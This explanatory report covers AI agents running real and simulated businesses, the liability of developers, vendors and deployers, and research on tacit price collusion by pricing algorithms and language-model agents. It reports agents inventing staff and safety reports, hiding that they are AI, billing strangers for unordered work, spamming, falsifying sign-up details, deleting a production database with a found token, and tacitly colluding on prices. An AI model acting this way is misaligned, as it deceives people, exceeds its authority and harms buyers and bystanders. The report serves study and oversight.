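# Autonomous AI Agents in Competitive Markets: Collusion, Liability and Oversight

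## What it means to let an AI agent run a business

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that most businesses using such agents still keep them to narrow jobs, such as answering customers or processing refunds, and have staff take over the harder cases. But an agent can also run an entire small business. It can choose the stock, bargain with suppliers, set prices, answer complaints and, if it has an email account, write to competitors. A few companies have tried this with real money, and researchers have tried it many times in simulation.

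### The parts of a business agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. The model cannot run a business alone. It has no bank account, and it retains nothing between sessions unless someone supplies the earlier text again. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, provides what it lacks.

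The scaffolding works in a loop. It sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), a record of recent events and a list of tools. The model replies with text, which can include a request to use a tool, for example to set the price of water to $1.70 or send an email to the wholesaler. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for the next step. No one has to act between steps. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, a full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

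The agent gets its goal from the system prompt. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, gives its agent $500 to start with, charges it $2 a day for the machine, and writes that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The agent has to work out how to make the money. With older pricing software, a shop writes a rule that anyone can read and check, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Models have become rather good at finding their own ways to make money. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes the year with about $15,500 on average.

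An agent that runs a business needs a separate memory system, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and months of trading records exceed that limit. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, met this problem in 2025, when it let one of them run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. As Anthropic explains in *Project Vend*, the agent had a tool for keeping notes on things like balances and projected cash flow. Notes can also affect how an agent responds to competitors. If it writes down in March that a rival shop matches every price cut within a day, it can still act on that in August.

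An agent's tools determine what it can do in the outside world, including which kinds of misconduct are open to it. The Project Vend agent could search the web, write emails, talk to customers over a workplace chat service and change the prices at the checkout. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler for the experiment and also restocked the fridge. Other agents can make payments. An agent that can see a rival's price and change its own can follow the rival's price increases, but to strike a bargain with the rival, it also needs a way to exchange messages.

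### The companies behind the agent

Up to four parties are involved in building and running a business agent. The developer trains the underlying model. The vendor builds a pricing or business agent on that model and sells it. The deployer is the business in whose name the agent trades. The operator configures the agent and runs it day to day, and may be the deployer's own staff or a contractor.

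In an accident in April 2026, the developer, vendor and deployer of an AI agent were separate companies, although the accident concerned software rather than trade. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent hit a problem with its login credentials at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database. Anthropic, which had trained the model, was the developer. Cursor, which sells the coding agent, was the vendor. PocketOS was the deployer and, as far as the account goes, also the operator.

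One firm may fill several roles. In Project Vend, Anthropic both trained the model and hosted the shop, while Andon Labs looked after the tooling and the shelves. A shop owner who connects a model to a checkout without buying a ready-made agent does the vendor's work as well as the deployer's. A large retailer that trained its own model, built an agent on it and ran that agent in its own shops would be all four parties at once.

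The roles matter because each party controls something different. The developer shapes the model's default behavior. The vendor writes the scaffolding and often much of the system prompt. The operator can change the settings and is best placed to notice trouble, and the deployer keeps the profit. More parties can become involved while the agent is running. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that an agent may pass parts of a job to other companies' agents, and the deployer may not know which ones took part.

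### Three meanings of "without constraints"

Saying that an agent runs a business "without legal or regulatory constraints" can mean that its instructions contain no legal limits, that no human supervises it, or that no statute addresses AI agents specifically. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an agent with a page of legal rules in its prompt might run for months without human supervision.

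An owner who tells an agent only to "maximise profit" has told it nothing about the law. BusinessDay, in *Claude Opus 4.6 outperforms peers in business simulation*, reported that the agent in one of Andon Labs' simulations was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Even without legal instructions, training gives an agent some limits. When Anthropic's employees tried to make the agent running their office shop misbehave, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances. *Agentic AI*, a briefing from the law firm Linklaters (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), warns that even an agent told to obey competition law may treat it as a side-constraint on its main objective, profit. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

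Autonomous agents vary in how closely people supervise them. Nobody approves every action, but a person may still approve large payments, read a sample of the emails each week, or look only at the bank balance. The agent in Andon Labs' simulation is nearly unsupervised, and its prompt states that the company "will not provide any additional help or support". The office shop's agent was less isolated, since customers argued with it about its prices and Andon Labs' staff corrected it when it invented a colleague. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK regulator, the CMA, advises businesses to go further and keep a human in the loop who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions.

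The absence of a statute about agents is the meaning most likely to mislead, because general competition and consumer law already binds people and companies, whatever tools they use. It is roughly true that no statute deals specifically with agents. The US law firm FKKS observes that the drafters of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, did not have agents specifically in mind. Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026, which Srinivasan calls the first from any government.

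Regulators in Europe and the United States have taken this position. The European Commission wrote in its Horizontal Guidelines, which Prompers and colleagues quote, that firms cannot escape liability by arguing that algorithms determined their prices. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. In the United States, Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has refused to treat agents as independent actors. These are regulators' readings of existing law, not court rulings about autonomous agents. FKKS expects the courts to reach a similar conclusion, since an agent cannot pay damages or appear before a judge.

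California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not determine which of them is liable.

### Why price-fixing is illegal

Price-fixing is an agreement among competitors to raise, lower, maintain or stabilise prices. The FTC explains that the agreement need not be in writing and that a court may infer it from the competitors' behaviour.

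Agreements between competitors on price are banned because they harm buyers. When two shops compete, each knows that a customer who finds its water too expensive can go to the other, and this pushes the price down towards what the water costs to supply. If the shops agree on a price, the customer gains nothing by switching. Buyers pay more, some go without, and nobody gets better water in exchange. The FTC's *Competition Counts*, a brochure for the public, ranks such agreements among the most serious practices the agency deals with, because price is usually the main way sellers compete.

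Under US law, once the government or a private party proves a plain price-fixing agreement, the sellers have no defence, even if the price was reasonable or they were avoiding a ruinous price war. Individuals face up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million. According to the FTC, companies face fines of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence.

### Two shops selling water

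Suppose two shops each let an agent sell bottled water, which costs the shops $1.50 a bottle. Each shop sells 500 bottles a week. The competitive price, at which each seller maximises its own profit without coordinating, is $1.70. Both agents instead charge $2.50 for 50 weeks.

Buyers therefore pay 80 cents too much for every bottle. The overcharge is this difference times the quantity bought:

$0.80 × 1,000 bottles × 50 weeks = $40,000

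Neither owner asked for this, but each asked for profit and got it. At $1.70, a shop makes 20 cents on each of its 500 bottles, or $100 a week. At $2.50, it makes $500 a week. Economists call a price like $2.50, held above the competitive price, supracompetitive.

The example keeps weekly sales fixed to simplify the arithmetic. In a real market, some people would stop buying water at $2.50, and the overcharge does not include their loss. The figures are invented, but agents have come up with similar ones. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a simulation in which competing agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and one proposed that none of them sell below $2.15.

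### Explicit and tacit collusion

Whether the two shops have broken the law depends less on the $2.50 than on how the agents arrived at it.

Perhaps one agent emailed the other to propose $2.50, and the other accepted. Explicit collusion means that competitors communicate and agree on prices, customers or products. An exchange like this between human sellers would plainly be illegal, and using software to carry out the agreement would not excuse them. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes a 2016 case against two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and then used pricing software to keep to the deal. People made that agreement, whereas no person agreed to anything in the case of the two water shops. Whether messages between agents amount to an agreement between their owners is a separate legal question.

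Alternatively, the agents may never have exchanged a message. One agent tried $1.90 and saw the other follow, then tried $2.10, and so on up to $2.50. Each agent could see from its records that the rival would match a price cut within a day, so any gain from cutting would be brief. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without communicating or agreeing. The buyers lose the same $40,000. Yet purely parallel conduct is not in itself unlawful, as Prompers and colleagues note, and the FTC tells companies that they may charge the same price as a competitor as long as the decision is not based on an agreement or coordination.

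There are reasons for this apparent gap in the law. Prices often move together innocently. In an example from the FTC, petrol stations in one town may all raise their prices on the same day because crude oil went up. A shop that matches a rival's price cut is also reacting to the rival, which is what buyers want from competition. A ban on reacting would catch both the petrol stations and the shop.

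Competitors can also coordinate through a shared third party instead of directly, which is called a hub-and-spoke arrangement. For example, both shops might buy their agents from the same vendor, whose software has access to each shop's confidential sales data and recommends $2.50 to both. The CMA warns that this kind of indirect exchange can be illegal in the UK, and that the vendor can be held to account as well as the shops.

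### What the example leaves open

An owner deciding whether to trust such an agent would want to know how often agents told only to make money end up at $2.50, how they get there, and whether a different model or a better prompt would prevent it. There is some reason to worry, because TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in Andon Labs' simulation while fabricating supplier bids. But a model may behave differently in a real shop than in a simulated one.

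The buyers want the $40,000 back, but it is possible that nobody owes it to them if the agents never communicated. The owners gained from the price, though neither chose it. The vendor may have written the prompt, the developer trained the model, and a contractor may have been the only person who opened the logs.

Collusion by an agent is hard to detect from profits or prices alone. An owner who checks only the bank balance sees $500 a week, where competition would have brought $100, and has good reason to leave the agent alone. Officials can see that two shops charge the same price, but that does not prove collusion. To learn more, somebody has to read the agent's messages, notes and instructions, or test how its prices respond to the rival's. The owner could do this most easily but has a financial incentive not to.

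## Agents that have traded with real money

Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents trade with real money. The best agents make large profits in simulation, but most businesses that agents have run with real customers have lost money, largely because of the agents' poor judgement. The main success so far has been the office vending machine. A few agents have deceived people or billed them for work they never ordered.

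### The office shop

Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, began as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nearly all the shop's customers were Anthropic employees.

Claudius lost money, largely because it gave in to its customers. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but brought them back within days. It also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request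 in mind.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) and added tools that let Claudius always see what each item had cost and take payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which could refuse discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite the chief executive. New instructions that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the chief executive did. Weeks at a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

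The more profitable agents still knew little about the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and both agents were ready to go ahead. The US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans this kind of contract, and the chief executive cancelled the plan as soon as another employee mentioned the law. Claudius also offered an employee work as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases the agents seem to have overlooked the law rather than decided to break it.

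Anthropic's staff grew tired of tricking the agent Claudius, so the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. The reporters persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

### Seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms. More than 500 people used them, and sales passed $14,000 by August 2025. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

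One agent ran a "happy hour" promotion that offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent granted $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether it could afford the promotion, the agent calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

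Agents also made things up. When an Andon Labs employee asked who kept prices fair, one agent described a pricing team that did not exist and, when pressed, named its four members. An agent running on the same model, asked for the latest safety inspection report, made up findings and a link for a report that did not exist. Almost all the deception that Andon Labs found was of this type, in which an agent invents something to please the person asking rather than to increase profit. Somebody could still get hurt by relying on a fake safety inspection.

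People stopped some of the worst mistakes. Andon Labs required a human to complete every purchase, which stopped a scam in which customers copied an employee's profile on the chat service and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs also used other AI models to monitor the agents' messages, but each monitor was given only a short stretch of the record, which was often too little to establish whether an agent was telling the truth.

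Newer models did better. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs.

### Bargaining on behalf of employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used agents to represent both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and how much they would pay. Each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled with one another in a chat channel, and no employee could approve or veto a deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

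Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once to compare models. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical sale. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that its estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at picking which deals to pursue.

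The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

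Anthropic carried out only the deals from a market in which every agent ran on Opus, so nobody lost money to a stronger model. In ordinary commerce, people with weaker models would lose money, and a buyer who does not notice paying too much has no reason to complain.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs moved on to harder businesses in April 2026. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company's explanation that "running vending machines is too easy" for the latest models. The company opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna predicted that it would do so within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. The same month, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Both agents hired people to do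 the physical work.

Both businesses were still losing money in September because of rent and wages, according to technews. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000, including some setup costs. Mona had arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers without much trouble. It did much worse at daily ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings, according to *Mona, the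 AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

According to dev.ua, Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it thought saying so would scare off good candidates. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna lied about its actions and spied on employees. An AI wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence on its own.

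### Businesses built in three days

The worst misconduct came from agents given a blunt instruction and few rules. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each received $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." None earned anything from a customer.

An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of software code and advertised them by bulk email. When it hit the email providers' limits, it switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to recipients. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' addresses from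 a public forum and sent them so much email that one started a thread to ask who else was getting it. Bottleneck Labs learned of the problem from recipients' complaints, then halted both agents and voided the invoices.

Andon Labs set tighter rules for its own contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours.

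| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending very little. It also interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable found buyers but overspent on advertising. Its funeral-programme business had the highest revenue, $338, and the largest loss, $503. The total loss was $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models.

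The misconduct was milder than in the earlier trial. Gemini twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, whereas Fable refused to give a false date. The ban on unsolicited messages may explain why nobody reported spam, but the models were also different, so comparing the two trials cannot show how much the rules helped.

### Who could stop the agents, and who paid

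In almost every trial, the company running the experiment could switch the agent off and paid for its losses. Anthropic and Andon Labs had this role for the office shop, and Andon Labs had it for the other vending machines, the San Francisco shop, the café and the 15 online businesses. Bottleneck Labs lost about $360 of the money it had handed out and spent another $2,800 on running the models. In Project Deal, by contrast, the agents bargained in the employees' names and the employees had to accept the results, although Anthropic's $100 reduced what they could lose.

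The agents usually traded under a business name, such as "Vendings and Stuff" for the office shop, but people or companies took on the larger commitments. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease for its shop and, as Fortune (2026) reports, formally employs the shop's workers. The café's website names an operating company, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. In the December contest, Astra would not accept even a website's terms of service on behalf of a business.

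Smaller contracts often went through without anyone checking them. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, states that no human approved Luna's orders for tinned seafood or its deals to sell art on commission. The post also states, "If this store fails, it's my failure", although Andon Labs is still responsible for paying the rent.

The experiments' profit figures leave out the burden on people who had never agreed to take part. Job seekers had to deal with the spam. In Stockholm, Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit using an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*.

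### Competent shopkeepers, untested rivals

Current agents can open a business within days and handle most of its routine tasks. Their main weakness seems to be winning enough customers to cover costs. In the December contest, all 12 sales came through Google's advertising, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. Andon Labs thinks agents are getting close to running a profitable business on their own, and the vending machines' progress during 2025 offers some support for this view.

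The trials provide much less evidence about collusion. Two sellers can hold prices up only if they sell similar things to the same customers and compete long enough for one to respond to the other's price cuts. The office shop's nearest competitor was a staff fridge that offered free Coke Zero, and Claudius kept charging $3 for the same drink. Project Deal had dozens of sellers, but they mostly sold one-off second-hand items. The 15 online businesses sold different things and ran for only three days. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* describes several agents selling T-shirts at the same time, which is closer to a market with rivals. But one agent was stuck until human administrators worked out that it had been clicking in the wrong places.

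The lack of reported price-fixing in these trials is therefore not very reassuring. In the onion contract, two agents accepted an illegal deal simply because a customer suggested it, which is some cause for concern. Agents that agree so readily might also accept a rival's proposal to raise prices, but so far the evidence on that comes from simulated markets.

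## How pricing agents can keep prices high without communicating

Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each would lose more from a price war than it would gain by undercutting the other. In simulated markets, pricing software often ends up at such prices. Older programs needed up to a million rounds of trial and error to reach them, while agents built on language models often need fewer than 200. Some differences between the agents can lower prices, but others have no effect. There is still little evidence from real markets.

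### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose the two water shops both charge $2.50 and make $500 a week each. Each shop's rule is to charge $2.50 as long as both shops did so the week before, and otherwise to charge the competitive price, $1.70, from then on. If one shop cuts its price to $2.40, it wins most of the other's customers and sells 900 bottles instead of 500. At 90 cents profit a bottle, it makes $810 that week. From the following week, both shops charge $1.70 and make $100 a week each.

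The shop that undercuts gains $310 once and then loses $400 every week. Whether undercutting is worth it depends on how much the shop values later profits, which economists express as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A shop with a δ of 0.9 values a dollar next week at 90 cents today, while one with a δ of 0 cares only about this week.

Let C be the weekly profit from cooperating, D the profit in the week of undercutting, and N the profit from competing. A shop that always cooperates gets

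C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A shop that undercuts gets D once and N in every later week:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as undercutting when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

For the water shops, the threshold is (810 − 500) / (810 − 100), or about 0.44. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that both sellers must meet this condition in a simple two-seller market, and that the threshold rises with the price they try to hold. The condition assumes that neither shop knows when the market will end. A shop that knew which week was its last could undercut the other that week without risking a price war.

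Fast repricing makes the condition easy to meet. The example uses a week because that is how long the rival takes to respond. If the rival responds within a day, the undercutter makes just $44 extra before the price war starts. The threshold is still 0.44, but the discount factor now compares today with tomorrow, and few businesses value a dollar tomorrow much less than a dollar today. Even with weekly responses, a shop that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.998. At that rate, undercutting would pay off only if the rival took more than eight years to respond.

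The rival also has to notice the price cut. If it notices with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues show that the threshold becomes (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)). For the water shops, the threshold is 0.61 if the rival has an even chance of noticing and 0.89 if the chance is one in ten. Many online shops post their prices publicly, so a pricing agent can notice almost every cut.

Still, the condition shows only that a price of $2.50 could last. Competing at $1.70 forever is also stable, and the condition does not explain how two sellers who never talk would settle on the same high price and the same rule for defending it. Researchers have mostly studied this question by running pricing software in simulated markets.

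### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

Most of the early experiments used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that doesn't involve language. A Q-learning agent starts with no information about demand or competition. It keeps a table with a row for every situation it might face and a column for every price it might charge. In the standard experiment, a situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the agent's total discounted profit if it charges that price in that situation and chooses well afterwards.

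In each period, the agent finds the row for the last pair of prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in order to explore, and it does this less and less as time goes on. Then it observes its profit and updates the cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new row)

The learning rate, α, determines how much a single period changes an estimate. Suppose a water shop's agent charges $2.50 and earns $500 that week, its old estimate is $8,000, and the best estimate in the new row is also $8,000. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × $8,000 + 0.15 × ($500 + 0.95 × $8,000), or $8,015. If both shops kept charging $2.50, the estimate would slowly climb to $10,000, the discounted value of $500 a week forever.

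This formula has no term for cooperation or punishment, but the agent can still learn to retaliate. Because the rival's last price helps determine the row, the agent can learn to charge one price after the rival has undercut it and another when the rival has not.

### The 2020 experiment and its price wars

In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which most later work builds on. They put two Q-learning agents in a simulated market where each unit costs $1 to supply. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would charge about $1.93. They measured collusion by the profit gain:

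profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means monopoly profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that the agents in the 2020 experiment scored about 0.85. If $2.50 were the monopoly price for water, each shop would reach that score by making $440 a week in profit.

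Calvano and his co-authors then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back to their earlier level. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of agents, the rival's price fell on average from $1.78 to $1.47, the competitive price. In 98% of pairs, both agents returned to their old pattern, typically after about five periods. The forced cut lost money for the agent that made it in 92% of pairs. The agents' behavior looks very much like the water shops' rule, except that the agents go back to high prices after a short price war.

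### High prices without threats

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the price war was a punishment and found good reasons to doubt that it was. When they forced an agent to raise its price, which helps the rival, the rival cut its price much as it did in the price war. They also matched the trained agents against a program that would cooperate until its opponent undercut it and then compete forever. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut this program within four periods and never got the high price back.

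Undercutting could also have raised an agent's profits. A single price cut followed by a return to the old behaviour usually lost money, but an agent using the best possible strategy against its partner would have earned 17.5% more on average. The agents never found such a strategy because, as they explored less, they stopped trying the prices that would have revealed it.

Suppose that while the two water shops' agents are experimenting, their prices happen to move up and down together. Each agent then records $500 in weeks at $2.50 and $100 in weeks at $1.70, but has little data on what happens when one shop alone charges $2.40. Both agents settle on $2.50 without either learning to punish the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza that describes this kind of accidental link between two learning programs.

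Some algorithms raise prices even though they ignore their rivals' prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Most ended up near the competitive price, but two copies of UCB, a program that learns only from its own profits and favours prices it has rarely tried, stayed close to the maximum price. Such high prices may not last. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that Q-learning agents with no memory of past prices should eventually reach competitive prices if they keep exploring, but that patient agents take extremely long to get there.

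Retaliation may still help keep prices high against simple undercutting, even if a cleverer competitor could get around it. Calvano and his co-authors found that in about half of their runs, neither agent could gain by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs for longer, under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, down from 17.5%.

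Buyers pay too much in either case, but the explanation affects which remedies would work. If each agent had learned a general strategy of punishing undercutters, it would carry that strategy into a new market. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that had trained separately, a price-based version of the collusion score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Agents that keep learning can rebuild high prices with a new partner, but in the 2020 experiment this took tens of thousands of periods.

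### What language models do in the same market

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) began the research on language models as pricing agents by replacing the Q-learning agents in this market with GPT-4. In each period, the agent received its cost, the prices, sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer, and it could not send messages. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

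The experiment compared two prompts, each tested in 21 runs of 300 periods. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged the agent to experiment and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher with the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. An owner could write either prompt without thinking of collusion. According to the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

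Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for an explanation of the high prices. Of 88,419 sentences about future plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose again. Its new prices were higher by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effect is modest and few notes mention price wars, so much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

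The agents also retaliated only mildly. When a rival charged 10 cents less than usual, an agent charged about 1 cent less in the next period with the first prompt, and about a fifth of a cent less with the second.

An agent's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to its conduct. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found that how accurately a model reported its reasoning did not predict how collusive its prices were.

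### Which differences between agents lower prices

The two agents in these experiments usually ran on the same model with the same instructions, but real competitors are likely to buy different AI products. Keppo and colleagues changed one thing at a time, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each set-up. The prompt gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" agents a discount factor of 0. They repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. The table gives the average price relative to the competitive price of $1.47.

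| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One cannot see the other's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Larger model and smaller model | +21% | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning agent | +2% to +8% | not tested |

The results for patience and information broadly fit the theory. A discount factor of 0 is below any threshold, so a short-sighted agent should undercut. An agent that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a cut. In one run, such an agent stayed at $1.60 and did not respond to its rival's attempts to raise prices, so the rival settled at $1.55 and won a larger share of customers.

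Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent also kept prices low, because the Q-learning agent changed its prices too erratically for the language model to follow. Pairing language models of different sizes hardly lowered prices, though the agents took more than twice as long to settle.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between language models is fragile, but in their own results, GPT-5-mini agents that differed in patience or information still set prices 36% to 42% above the competitive level. That was a larger markup than two identical DeepSeek agents reached. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents averaged $2.31, well above the monopoly price, which hurts buyers and earns the sellers less profit than the monopoly price would.

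More sellers should make collusion harder, since a seller that undercuts can take customers from more rivals. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in the same market. The four agents' average price of $1.63 was therefore about 23% above the competitive level, much the same as with two sellers. For five sellers, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, so their final prices of around $1.51 were about 15% above it. Extra sellers therefore protected buyers much less than the reported percentages suggest, although they did slow the agents down, and groups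 of five never settled on a price.

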